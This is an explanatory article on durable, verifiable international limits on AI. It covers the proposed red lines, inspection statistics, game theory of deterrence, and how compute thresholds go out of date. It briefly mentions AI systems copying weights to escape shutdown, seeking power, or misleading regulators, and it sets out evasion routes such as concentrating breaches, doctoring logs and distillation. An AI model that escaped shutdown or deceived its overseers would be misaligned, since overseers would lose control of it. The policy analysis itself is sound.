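# Durable and verifiable limits on permitted AI capabilities, and the role of independent review

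## What a continuing limit on AI is

A continuing limit on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that forbids or caps something in AI for an open-ended period. Examples include a law against using AI to score citizens and a treaty that would keep every company's training runs below a certain size until the treaty's members decide otherwise. A six-month pause does not count, and neither does a duty to test a model before release, which by itself forbids or caps nothing. Campaigners and diplomats mostly speak of "red lines", meaning outright prohibitions, but continuing limits also include ceilings and limits on speed.

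A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Training sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring how far its output is from the target and adjusting the weights slightly. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both happen on AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, but a handful can run a single copy afterwards. The weights of even a large model fit on one or two portable drives, and anyone who copies them has the model.

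Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so last year's frontier model may not be one today.

### Five things a limit can apply to

Anyone who has to check limits on AI will find it useful to distinguish limits on a use, a behaviour, a capability, an input and a pace, because the evidence of a breach is different for each. Advocates usually sort limits into only two groups. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a Forum council on AI, separates unacceptable uses, where the rule binds people, from unacceptable behaviours, where the rule binds the system whatever its user asks for. Lists of "behaviours" tend to mix what a system does with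 what it could do, and they leave out rules on resources and speed.

Scoring citizens by their conduct is a use of AI. All 193 member states of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against it in 2021, according to the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments, and the EU has banned it by law. The model involved may be ordinary, and an inspector could examine it at length and find nothing wrong. To detect a violation, an observer would have to see that the model was given records about people and produced scores, and that officials granted or refused things because of those scores. That evidence is in administrative files and with the people affected, and it often surfaces after the harm. Russell and the other council members therefore expect penalties after the fact to be the normal way of governing uses.

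A limit on behaviour is breached when a particular event happens. If a model may not copy itself without human approval, the breach occurs when its weights start running on a machine where nobody authorised them. To establish this, an observer would need evidence of the copy, such as network logs, and access to the operator's records to check that nobody had approved it.

Drafters often word limits on behaviour as limits on capability. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, declared in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that no AI system "should be able to" replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly approved the step and helped with it. A model that could copy itself without that approval and help would break the rule even if it never did so. The clearest case of a capability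 limit is a ban on models that substantially help people to build a biological weapon. To check whether a model breaks this ban, an observer would have to compare how far people get with it and without it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a summary of a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, recommends such comparisons, or "uplift studies", for another capability, mass manipulation. Researchers compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working by itself. A large difference shows that the model has the capability, but a small one does not show that the model lacks it, because other people or other prompts might get further.

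Inputs are the resources and research that go into a model. The standard example of a limit on inputs is a ceiling on training compute, which an observer can check by multiplication. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that rate for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. The observer needs to know the number and type of chips, how hard and how long they ran, and whether all the work went into one model. Most of this can be learned without examining the model itself. A ban on a line of research is harder to check. Some participants at the London meeting favoured outright bans on models that update their own weights while running. A small team can explore that idea on modest hardware, so an observer would have to read code and experiment records, or hear from someone on the team.

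A limit on pace might bar any company's best model from improving more in a year than models improved in an average year of the previous decade. To detect a breach, an observer would need scores on the same scale from the start and end of the year, for models the company keeps for internal use as well as those it sells. The main worry behind such proposals is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. Participants in London recognized that this is hard to limit because AI already helps to train AI, and the process has no obvious point at which to draw a line, so any threshold will look arbitrary to somebody.

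### Durable, verifiable, correct, complete

A limit is durable if it still binds, and keeps its intended meaning, after technology, leaders and incentives have changed. It is verifiable if an outsider can establish, without relying on the bound party's word, that the party is keeping to it. Verification is the set of methods for establishing this.

A limit can be durable or verifiable without being both. Suppose a group of states wants to prevent AI from helping novices to make biological weapons. It might cap training compute at 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors at a known data centre could check compliance from the number of chips and the hours they ran, so the rule is verifiable there. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, a tension that The Future Society also records, so after some years a model well under the cap may be able to give novices that help while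 the cap is still in force. The states might instead forbid the capability itself, whatever the size of the model. Better training methods would not make that rule obsolete, so it is durable as long as the political will behind it lasts. But outsiders cannot measure the capability directly and have to infer from tests that a model lacks it.

Verification involves checking two things, which nuclear inspectors call correctness and completeness. Suppose a company declares three data centres and the twelve training runs that took place in them. The declaration is correct if the chips are there and the logs match the runs. It is complete if there is no fourth data centre or thirteenth run that the company should have declared. Inspectors can test correctness by examining what the company declared. To test completeness, they must search for what it left out, and failing to find a hidden site is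 weaker evidence than finding a declared one in order. AI work that a limit covers and that someone hides from inspectors is called undeclared development. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Such a body would have to check both correctness and completeness.

### Where the demand came from

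The IDAIS scientists' statement of March 2024, from which later proposals have borrowed heavily, sets out five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, take actions that unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth line is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four. This ban on deception makes verification possible, because testers can't check the other limits if a model fools them. IDAIS also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, and to open world markets only to countries whose rules had passed an international audit.

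Eighteen months later, two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, took the idea to the United Nations, launching the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the General Assembly in September 2025. It has since gathered more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories want governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers give ten examples of red lines but endorse none, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats. They think a treaty needs a clear list of prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent body to oversee it. Their own timetable was more modest than the call's deadline, and was to end in December 2026 with either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial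 statement opening them.

By early December 2026 governments had reached no such agreement, though they had issued many weaker statements. 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. They called for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to "explore" an institution that could enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they named no threshold. The United States opposed this approach entirely. President Trump told the General Assembly that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the Security Council the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against a drift "toward global governance",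 according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same article mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which falls short of a shared prohibition.

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the nearest thing to a joint commitment by states and companies. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, and support for outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration lists no prohibitions. CeSIA complained that it was too weak, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states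 to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A framework completed on that schedule would come almost eleven months after the Call's deadline, and it need not forbid anything.

Meanwhile the campaigners narrowed their request. In the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society call on governments, above all, to restrict recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. They object that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and they want a common threshold that independent parties verify.

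### What advocates ask of a workable red line

Russell and the other council members at the World Economic Forum give three criteria for a limit. The prohibited behaviour should be clearly defined and measurable. A violation should be obviously unacceptable, meaning that people widely recognise it as a severe harm. The limit should also apply in the same way across contexts, countries and times. They add that complying should require more than a simple filter on the model's output, because part of the purpose is to push developers towards better safety engineering.

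They then test their own candidates against the criteria, and several fall short. Bans on defamation and discrimination fail on universality because the law differs from country to country. "No advising on weapons of mass destruction", which almost every list includes, is hard to define clearly because what counts as useful advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. The three criteria also concern the wording of a prohibition, so a prohibition could satisfy all of them and still leave an outsider with no way to find a hidden breach.

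*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that drafters first identify behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not. They then use case studies to shrink the grey area between the two until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. The article treats self-replication as a promising case, because it involves identifiable actions, and power-seeking as a difficult one. Its trial definition of power-seeking is an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which seems to cover an AI agent installing a useful piece of software. Self-replication also has a grey area. Restoring a backup on an engineer's instruction is acceptable and copying weights to a rented server to escape shutdown is not, but a coding agent that starts a second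 copy of itself to share the work falls between the two.

Once the line is precise enough, the developer must prove that its system will stay behind it, as IDAIS also proposed. The OECD article considers whether developers of systems built on today's large language models can do this, and concludes that "probably they cannot". Nobody can reliably trace why such a model produces a given output, and training on human text may well instil the forbidden behaviour. A low average error rate is weak evidence, because attackers search deliberately for the inputs that defeat a safeguard. The article still supports the requirement, by analogy with nuclear power, where an operator must show an extremely low probability of failure before starting up a plant, whether or not anyone yet knows how to build one that safe. Read strictly, the requirement would turn a red line on behaviour into a ban on most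 current frontier models, which is far more than the 22 leaders or the Paris signatories have asked for. A looser reading would accept good test results in place of proof, but the limit would then be only as strong as the tests.

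## What inspections can and cannot prove in theory

One well-documented training run above a ceiling proves that a party has broken it, but no number of clean inspections can prove compliance, because inspectors could still find a breach at the next site or in the next year. Clean inspections can only make compliance more probable. How much more depends on how much the inspectors examine and how reliably they recognise a breach when they reach one.

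### Sampling declared sites

Suppose a country has declared N data centres and is breaking a limit in r of them. Inspectors do not know which, so they pick n sites at random and visit those. The chance that they reach at least one offending site is

1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible itineraries that happen to include only innocent sites. With 200 data centres, 4 of them in breach and 50 visits, that share is about 31 per cent, so the inspectors have a 69 per cent chance of reaching a breach. To raise the chance to 95 per cent they would have to visit 105 sites.

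If the country confines the breach to one site, the formula reduces to n/N. Fifty visits then give a 25 per cent chance of finding it, and a 95 per cent chance takes 190 visits, which is nearly every site. Sampling works well only against violations that have to be spread out. IAEA (1982), a statistical manual for nuclear inspectors, describes a fuel plant holding 12,000 items with 20 kilograms of uranium in each. Diverting 1,500 kilograms would mean falsifying 75 items, and inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of them by checking only 470. A developer who can fit a prohibited training run into one large cluster doesn't have to spread the violation out. Inspectors would therefore do better to visit the largest clusters every time and sample the rest. This is consistent with a result from arms control, reported by Avenhaus (2004) in *Applications of Inspection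 Games*, that effort should be highest where cheating is most profitable.

Inspectors who reach an offending site may also fail to notice the offence. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) separates the probability of selecting a bad item from the probability that the measurement then identifies it. Suppose inspectors at an offending data centre notice the breach half the time. For each possible number k of offending sites on the itinerary, the chance of visiting exactly k is multiplied by the chance of missing all k, which is (1/2)^k. The sum of these products is the chance of detecting nothing. The chance of detection falls from 69 to 41 per cent. It falls by less than half because some itineraries include two or more offending sites, which gives the inspectors another chance to notice a breach. This assumes that the misses are independent.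 If the country doctors its logs in a way that fools the inspectors either everywhere or nowhere, the chance of detection is 34 per cent.

Small violations are even harder to detect. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that methods based on sampling and approximation may fail to tell a small violation from statistical noise. They also expect an evader to study the whole system and target the check least likely to catch the violation, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check.

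A more basic limitation is that the formula needs a complete list of sites. A data centre that nobody declared cannot be selected for a visit. Random visits can therefore test whether a declaration is correct, but judging whether it is complete requires a different kind of reasoning.

### Clean years and the programme nobody can find

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose a government believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is running a secret AI programme, and that its own agencies would have a 70 per cent chance of finding such a programme in any given year. A year passes and they find nothing.

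Of 1,000 such rivals, 100 would have a secret programme and 900 would not. During the year, the agencies would find 70 of the 100. Among the 930 rivals where they found nothing, 30 would still have a programme, or about 3 per cent. After a second clean year, 9 of the remaining 909 rivals would have one, or about 1 per cent.

Now suppose that a fifth of secret programmes are so well hidden that the agencies could never find them. Of the original hundred, 20 are then impossible to find, and the other 80 are found at the same rate of 70 per cent a year. After the first clean year, 24 findable programmes and 20 hidden ones remain among 944 rivals, or 4.7 per cent. Later inspections find most of the 24 but none of the 20, so the probability settles at 20 out of 920, a little over 2 per cent.

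| Clean years in a row | Every programme can be found | A fifth can never be found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.2% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. After two or three years, more of the same searching adds almost nothing, and only a new method that reaches the hidden fifth can lower the figure further. The floor also depends on the observer's initial suspicion. A government that started at 50 per cent would end up at about 17 per cent on the same evidence, so two honest governments can see the same clean record for a decade and still disagree about whether to trust it.

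Over the life of a lasting limit, a rival that was complying may also stop. If each compliant rival has a 2 per cent chance of starting a programme each year, the probability that a rival has one never falls much below 1 per cent, even when every programme can be found. A clean record from five years ago is weak evidence of compliance this year, so inspectors have to keep searching.

Finding no evidence of a weapons programme does little to reassure observers who expect it to be well hidden. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that Iraq hid much of its weapons work for years, and that outsiders discovered parts of it only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. When US analysts later found no direct evidence of continuing programmes, they were not reassured, because they expected Iraq to hide them well. By Bayes' rule, if a programme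 would probably go undetected, failing to find one barely changes the probability that it exists. The analysts' reasoning was valid, but Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996.

### False alarms and late alarms

A single find proves a violation only if it is unambiguous. Much of what inspectors would see in a data centre is ambiguous, such as an unexplained rise in power use, a gap in the logs, or a few hundred chips that nobody can account for. A test can raise an alarm about an innocent party or miss a guilty one, and making it more sensitive usually reduces misses but causes more false alarms. If each visit to an innocent site has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 50 visits to a fully compliant country have about a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one.

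If the agencies raise a false alarm each year about 5 per cent of the 900 innocent rivals among the same 1,000, they raise 45 false alarms and 70 true ones, so about 61 per cent of alarms are correct. An alarm is therefore ample reason to look again, but a poor basis for sanctions. An agreement needs a procedure for resolving alarms, such as a follow-up visit, and this takes time.

If inspectors discover a breach only after the violator has gained its advantage, it may be too late to remedy. The game theory paper *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a "critical time" within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose. For AI, that time may shrink as a pause continues. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two countries that agree to pause when one is six months behind the other. Both keep adding chips during the pause. If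 the country behind secretly resumes work at the start, it needs 12 months to reach its rival's frozen position. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7, because it starts with more computing power. Under the same agreement, inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating would be in time at the start but too late a year later. The other country also needs time to restart its own work, so inspectors have even less time to detect cheating.

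### When inspection deters

Inspectors who cannot prove compliance may still make cheating not worth the risk. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections. In an inspection game, an inspector and an inspected party each choose a strategy knowing that the other is doing the same.

In the simplest version that Avenhaus gives for arms control, complying is worth 0 to the inspected party, an undetected breach brings a gain of d, and a detected breach costs a penalty of b. If inspectors catch a breach with probability p, the average payoff from cheating is (1 − p)d − pb. Cheating is worse than complying when

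p > d / (b + d)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, inspectors need to catch more than half of all breaches. If the penalty is three times the gain, catching a quarter is enough. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they need to catch 90 per cent. This last case applies to a party that expects a breach to give it a decisive lead over its rivals, unless they can threaten a comparably severe penalty.

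In Gan's worked example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. A country that cheats stands to gain 0.7 or, if caught, to lose 1.5 because its rival resumes racing. The condition for deterrence is therefore a timely detection chance of at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Governments may not want to rely on the other side calculating correctly when the consequences of a violation might be catastrophic. To reduce the success rate of a secret advance to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to find evidence almost eight times as fast. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so 32 per cent is not an estimate for any real treaty, but with any realistic payoffs, monitoring just sufficient to deter a breach would not reliably stop one.

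Monitoring must also cost less than each country gains from the pause. In the same example, the catch-up time keeps shrinking, so inspectors must work faster every month to keep cheating unattractive. After about 19 months, the cost of the necessary monitoring exceeds those gains, and both countries would rather race. If monitoring cost half as much, the arrangement would last until nearly month 32.

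False alarms make breaches harder to deter because they make compliance less safe. If a false alarm happens with probability α and the innocent party loses f from it, the required chance of detection rises to (d + fα)/(b + d). With a gain d and a penalty b of 10 each, a loss of 5 from a false accusation, and one false alarm in five, inspectors need to catch 55 per cent of breaches instead of 50. Avenhaus finds that steady compliance is also unstable when the inspector is free to skip inspections. If the other party always complied, inspecting would yield nothing except false alarms, so the inspector would stop, and the other party would then gain by cheating. Steady compliance becomes stable if the inspector has to verify regardless and credibly announces in advance how sensitive its tests will be. This is an argument for writing inspections into a limit instead of leaving them to each year's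 budget, since a finance ministry will want to cut them after a long run of clean results.

The timing of visits also affects how large a penalty is needed to deter cheating. Avenhaus considers a facility where an inspection at the end of each year is certain to reveal any breach, and where the gain from cheating grows with every month it continues. With no other visits, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain. Adding a mid-year visit that never misses a breach or raises a false alarm halves the required penalty, because nobody can then cheat for more than six months. If the inspected party must plan without seeing when the extra visit takes place, the required penalty drops to about 37 per cent of a year's gain. Unpredictable visits can therefore reduce the need for severe penalties, which governments find hard to agree on.

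All of these results assume that a penalty is certain once inspectors have found a breach. NIPP (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is typically reluctant to call out violations and act on them, because it wants to protect the agreement, and that it keeps complying long after the other side has stopped. Under the deterrence condition, if the gain from cheating equals the penalty, governments act on only half of the breaches they detect, and a cheat who escapes punishment keeps the gain, then even perfect detection would leave the cheat indifferent between complying and not.

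### Monitoring that reveals too much

Where detection is weak, the obvious remedy is to give inspectors more access. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them about their work and examine the hardware, which would make a secret training run extremely difficult. States have often refused this kind of access, and Coe and Vaynman suggest why a state might refuse even if it has nothing to hide.

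In one model of arms control, one state might arm and another wants to be sure that it does not. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, which requires a minimum level of openness. But inspectors also learn other things, such as where the defences are weak, that the monitoring state could use in a war or an arms race. Above some maximum level of openness, that state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal can satisfy both states, even though both would be better off with one.

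The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the state could allow enough inspection to make detection certain and lose nothing by it. On this account, the obstacle to arms control is that inspections for arming also expose other secrets, and mistrust alone would not prevent a deal.

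Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them, but he also lived there while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also handled his personal security. According to Coe and Vaynman, almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this sort, and US officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count from outside the dockyard, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspection. Britain opposed such inspection partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material were.

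The severity of the conflict depends on how closely inspectors have to look and what else they will see. Both factors are unfavourable for AI. Inspectors would have to look closely because the chips that train a prohibited model also train permitted ones. Doing so could expose the weights, which are the most valuable secret in the building and small enough to carry out in a bag. It could also expose military work, since data centres may serve military customers.

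The main reply is that inspections can be designed to confirm compliance without revealing much else. In the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, partly because American negotiators had found a way to use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones were built. Baker and colleagues think something similar is possible for large-scale AI. Devices vetted by both sides would confirm which models, data and code a data centre had used, and would report only the result of the check. They add that most of the hardware for this does not yet exist in a form that is secure against a determined state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites so that inspections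 reveal less, a cruder measure that needs no new science. A neutral inspectorate could also help if it reported only whether a state was complying. But Coe and Vaynman note that both sides have to trust it to be impartial and impossible to infiltrate, and the United States reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

These replies are much stronger for declared sites than for hidden ones. A sealed device can confirm what happened on the chips it is attached to, but someone has to look inside a military bunker to show that no chips are running there, and cryptography does not help with that. Similarly, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the explosives for a bomb. So the conflict between transparency and security may ease considerably when inspectors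 check whether a declaration is correct, but remain when they check whether it is complete.

States can sometimes avoid the conflict by choosing a broader limit. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which outsiders could have verified without inspections because they would not have had to tell a tractor factory from a tank factory. But the ban would also have eliminated civilian vehicles. Similarly, a ban on all AI training above a low ceiling would be easier to verify than a ban on training for particular purposes, but it would also block civilian training above that ceiling.

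### What the models leave out

Nobody can measure the quantities that go into these formulas. A government can count data centres, but its prior suspicion of a rival and the share of programmes that could never be found are judgements. Gan says that no evidence guides the value he assigns to strategic control. The structure of a model matters as much as its inputs. When Avenhaus changes only what the inspected party can observe, the inspector's best plan goes from a fixed date to a random one, and he warns that experience with one inspection problem is a poor guide to the next. Each model also omits drawbacks of monitoring that are central to another. A real agreement would have to withstand both the resources monitoring uses and the secrets it exposes, but Gan counts only the resources, while Coe and Vaynman count the secrets and treat the inspectors' budget as negligible.

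Most game-theoretic models of inspection assume that breaches are deliberate. That assumption fits a hidden data centre, but a company can exceed a capability limit unknowingly if its model develops an ability that nobody trained it to have. The threat of a penalty cannot deter an accidental breach, and it might discourage the company from testing for one.

The models also treat each state as a single actor with one set of interests, though leaders lose power, factions disagree and staff disclose information. Vaynman's later book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can create an opportunity for arms control. Internal divisions also affect detection, because a large secret project needs many people, any of whom might report it. Whether they do depends on how they feel about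 the work and what would happen to them afterwards. Iraq's biological weapons programme came to light because one man quarrelled with his relatives, a route to detection that no sampling plan would have covered.

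## How quickly technical thresholds go out of date

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked. None of these rules prohibits training a larger model, but a continuing limit could use training compute as a ceiling.

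Lawmakers had practical reasons for choosing compute. Developers and inspectors can both calculate it from the number of chips and the hours they run. A developer knows the figure before training starts, because it has to plan the run and reserve chips, so a rule can apply before the model exists. Nobody knows what a model can do until training is well under way. A large run is also hard to hide. A run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 32,000 chips like those in the earlier example for 90 days, and they draw as much electricity as a small town.

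Compute is only a proxy for capability, so how long a compute ceiling remains a useful limit depends on how quickly developers learn to get more capability from the same compute.

### How much cheaper the same capability gets

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean better training methods, cleaner data and more efficient designs. They usually measure it by how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it falls by a factor of about six.

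They first needed a scale of capability that covers several years. A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, is often useful for only a year or two before the best models answer nearly everything. Ho and colleagues, who work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each score follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

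where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models took several of the same tests, a computer can find the values that best fit all the scores together, and models that never took the same test end up on one scale. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

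The second step relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues estimated k within families of models that share the same algorithms and data but differ in compute. They had enough data for three families, all generations of Meta's LLaMA, and the average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for other models, and at the frontier it rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, log F can therefore fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, with no loss of capability, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

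At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The number of chips needed will fall from 32,000 to 5,400 and then to about 900. After about 15 months, a developer could stay under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a model as capable as one that reaches California's threshold today.

| Years from now | Fourfold gain a year | Sixfold | Twentyfold |
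|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

The outer columns show the central estimates from LLaMA 2 alone and LLaMA 3.1 alone. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no decay, to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

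The formula also assumes that algorithmic progress saves the same share of compute at every size of training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help little in small runs and much more in large ones, with the hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. If many innovations are like this, a rate measured at the frontier overstates how fast small runs catch up, and a low ceiling would go out of date more slowly than a high one. But small runs have improved a great deal too. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Part of that gain comes from using the chips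 more efficiently, which reduces training time but not the number of operations.

Even an outdated compute ceiling would delay new capabilities, though it would not prevent them. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and Ho and colleagues calculate that algorithms alone would add about 0.3 a year (with a range of 0.1 to 0.5) if compute stayed constant. At that rate, a step the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take nearly two years instead of one.

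### What the companies' own figures add

Outsiders have had to estimate training compute for models whose developers publish little. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. California's threshold of 10^26 operations, barely a year old, was therefore already too high to cover some of the most capable models in the world.

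The figure is Anthropic's own count. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification on Twitter that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Anthropic therefore did not get under the threshold by leaving out that stage. "Most" still allows exceptions, and a reply to the post suggests that the largest Claude models may exceed 10^26.

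Kaplan's remark about public estimates also applies to the sixfold figure, because the accuracy of b depends on the compute figures used to calculate it. If outsiders overestimated compute more for recent models than for older ones, algorithms have improved faster than Ho and colleagues calculated.

OpenAI's figures suggest that the pace may have changed since then. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by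 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. For scale, GPT-4.5's loss is about 0.028 below GPT-4o's, according to a table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post. An improvement of that size took 15 months at the old rate and takes about two months at the new one.

Loss falls when developers find better algorithms and also when they train on more compute. A graph of loss against time cannot separate the two, so it does not show that compute thresholds now go out of date seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another forum post, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep part of the graph partly reflects catching up and may flatten.

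The measurement is open to doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into units. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Less than a year of data from one company is not enough to decide between these readings, but it does show that basing a ten-year schedule on the trend from 2022 to 2025 would be risky.

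### Ways to stay under the line

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. The small model acquires part of the teacher's ability for a fraction of the compute, and a simple count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their analysis for this reason, so the sixfold rate does not include gains from distillation. A rule could add the teacher's compute to the small model's total, but a developer can collect answers from a rival's public model without knowing how much compute went into it. Distillation is most damaging to limits that governments adopt late, because a new limit does not affect powerful teachers that already exist.

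Distributed training does not change the total compute used, but it makes that total harder for an outsider to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that a violator could divide a large run among data centres of about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy six or seven such sites for 90 days. After one year of sixfold progress, a single site could produce an equally capable model in about 97 days.

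A training compute threshold does not count extra computation at inference. A developer can have a finished model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling in the pace of improvement to April 2024, around the time such reasoning models appeared. Inference may not explain all of the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out that developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning in the same few months. Reinforcement learning is a form of training, but a threshold covers it only if the count includes every stage of training, not just pretraining. One of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration. That measure came from a test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not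 focused on.

### Ways to keep a threshold current

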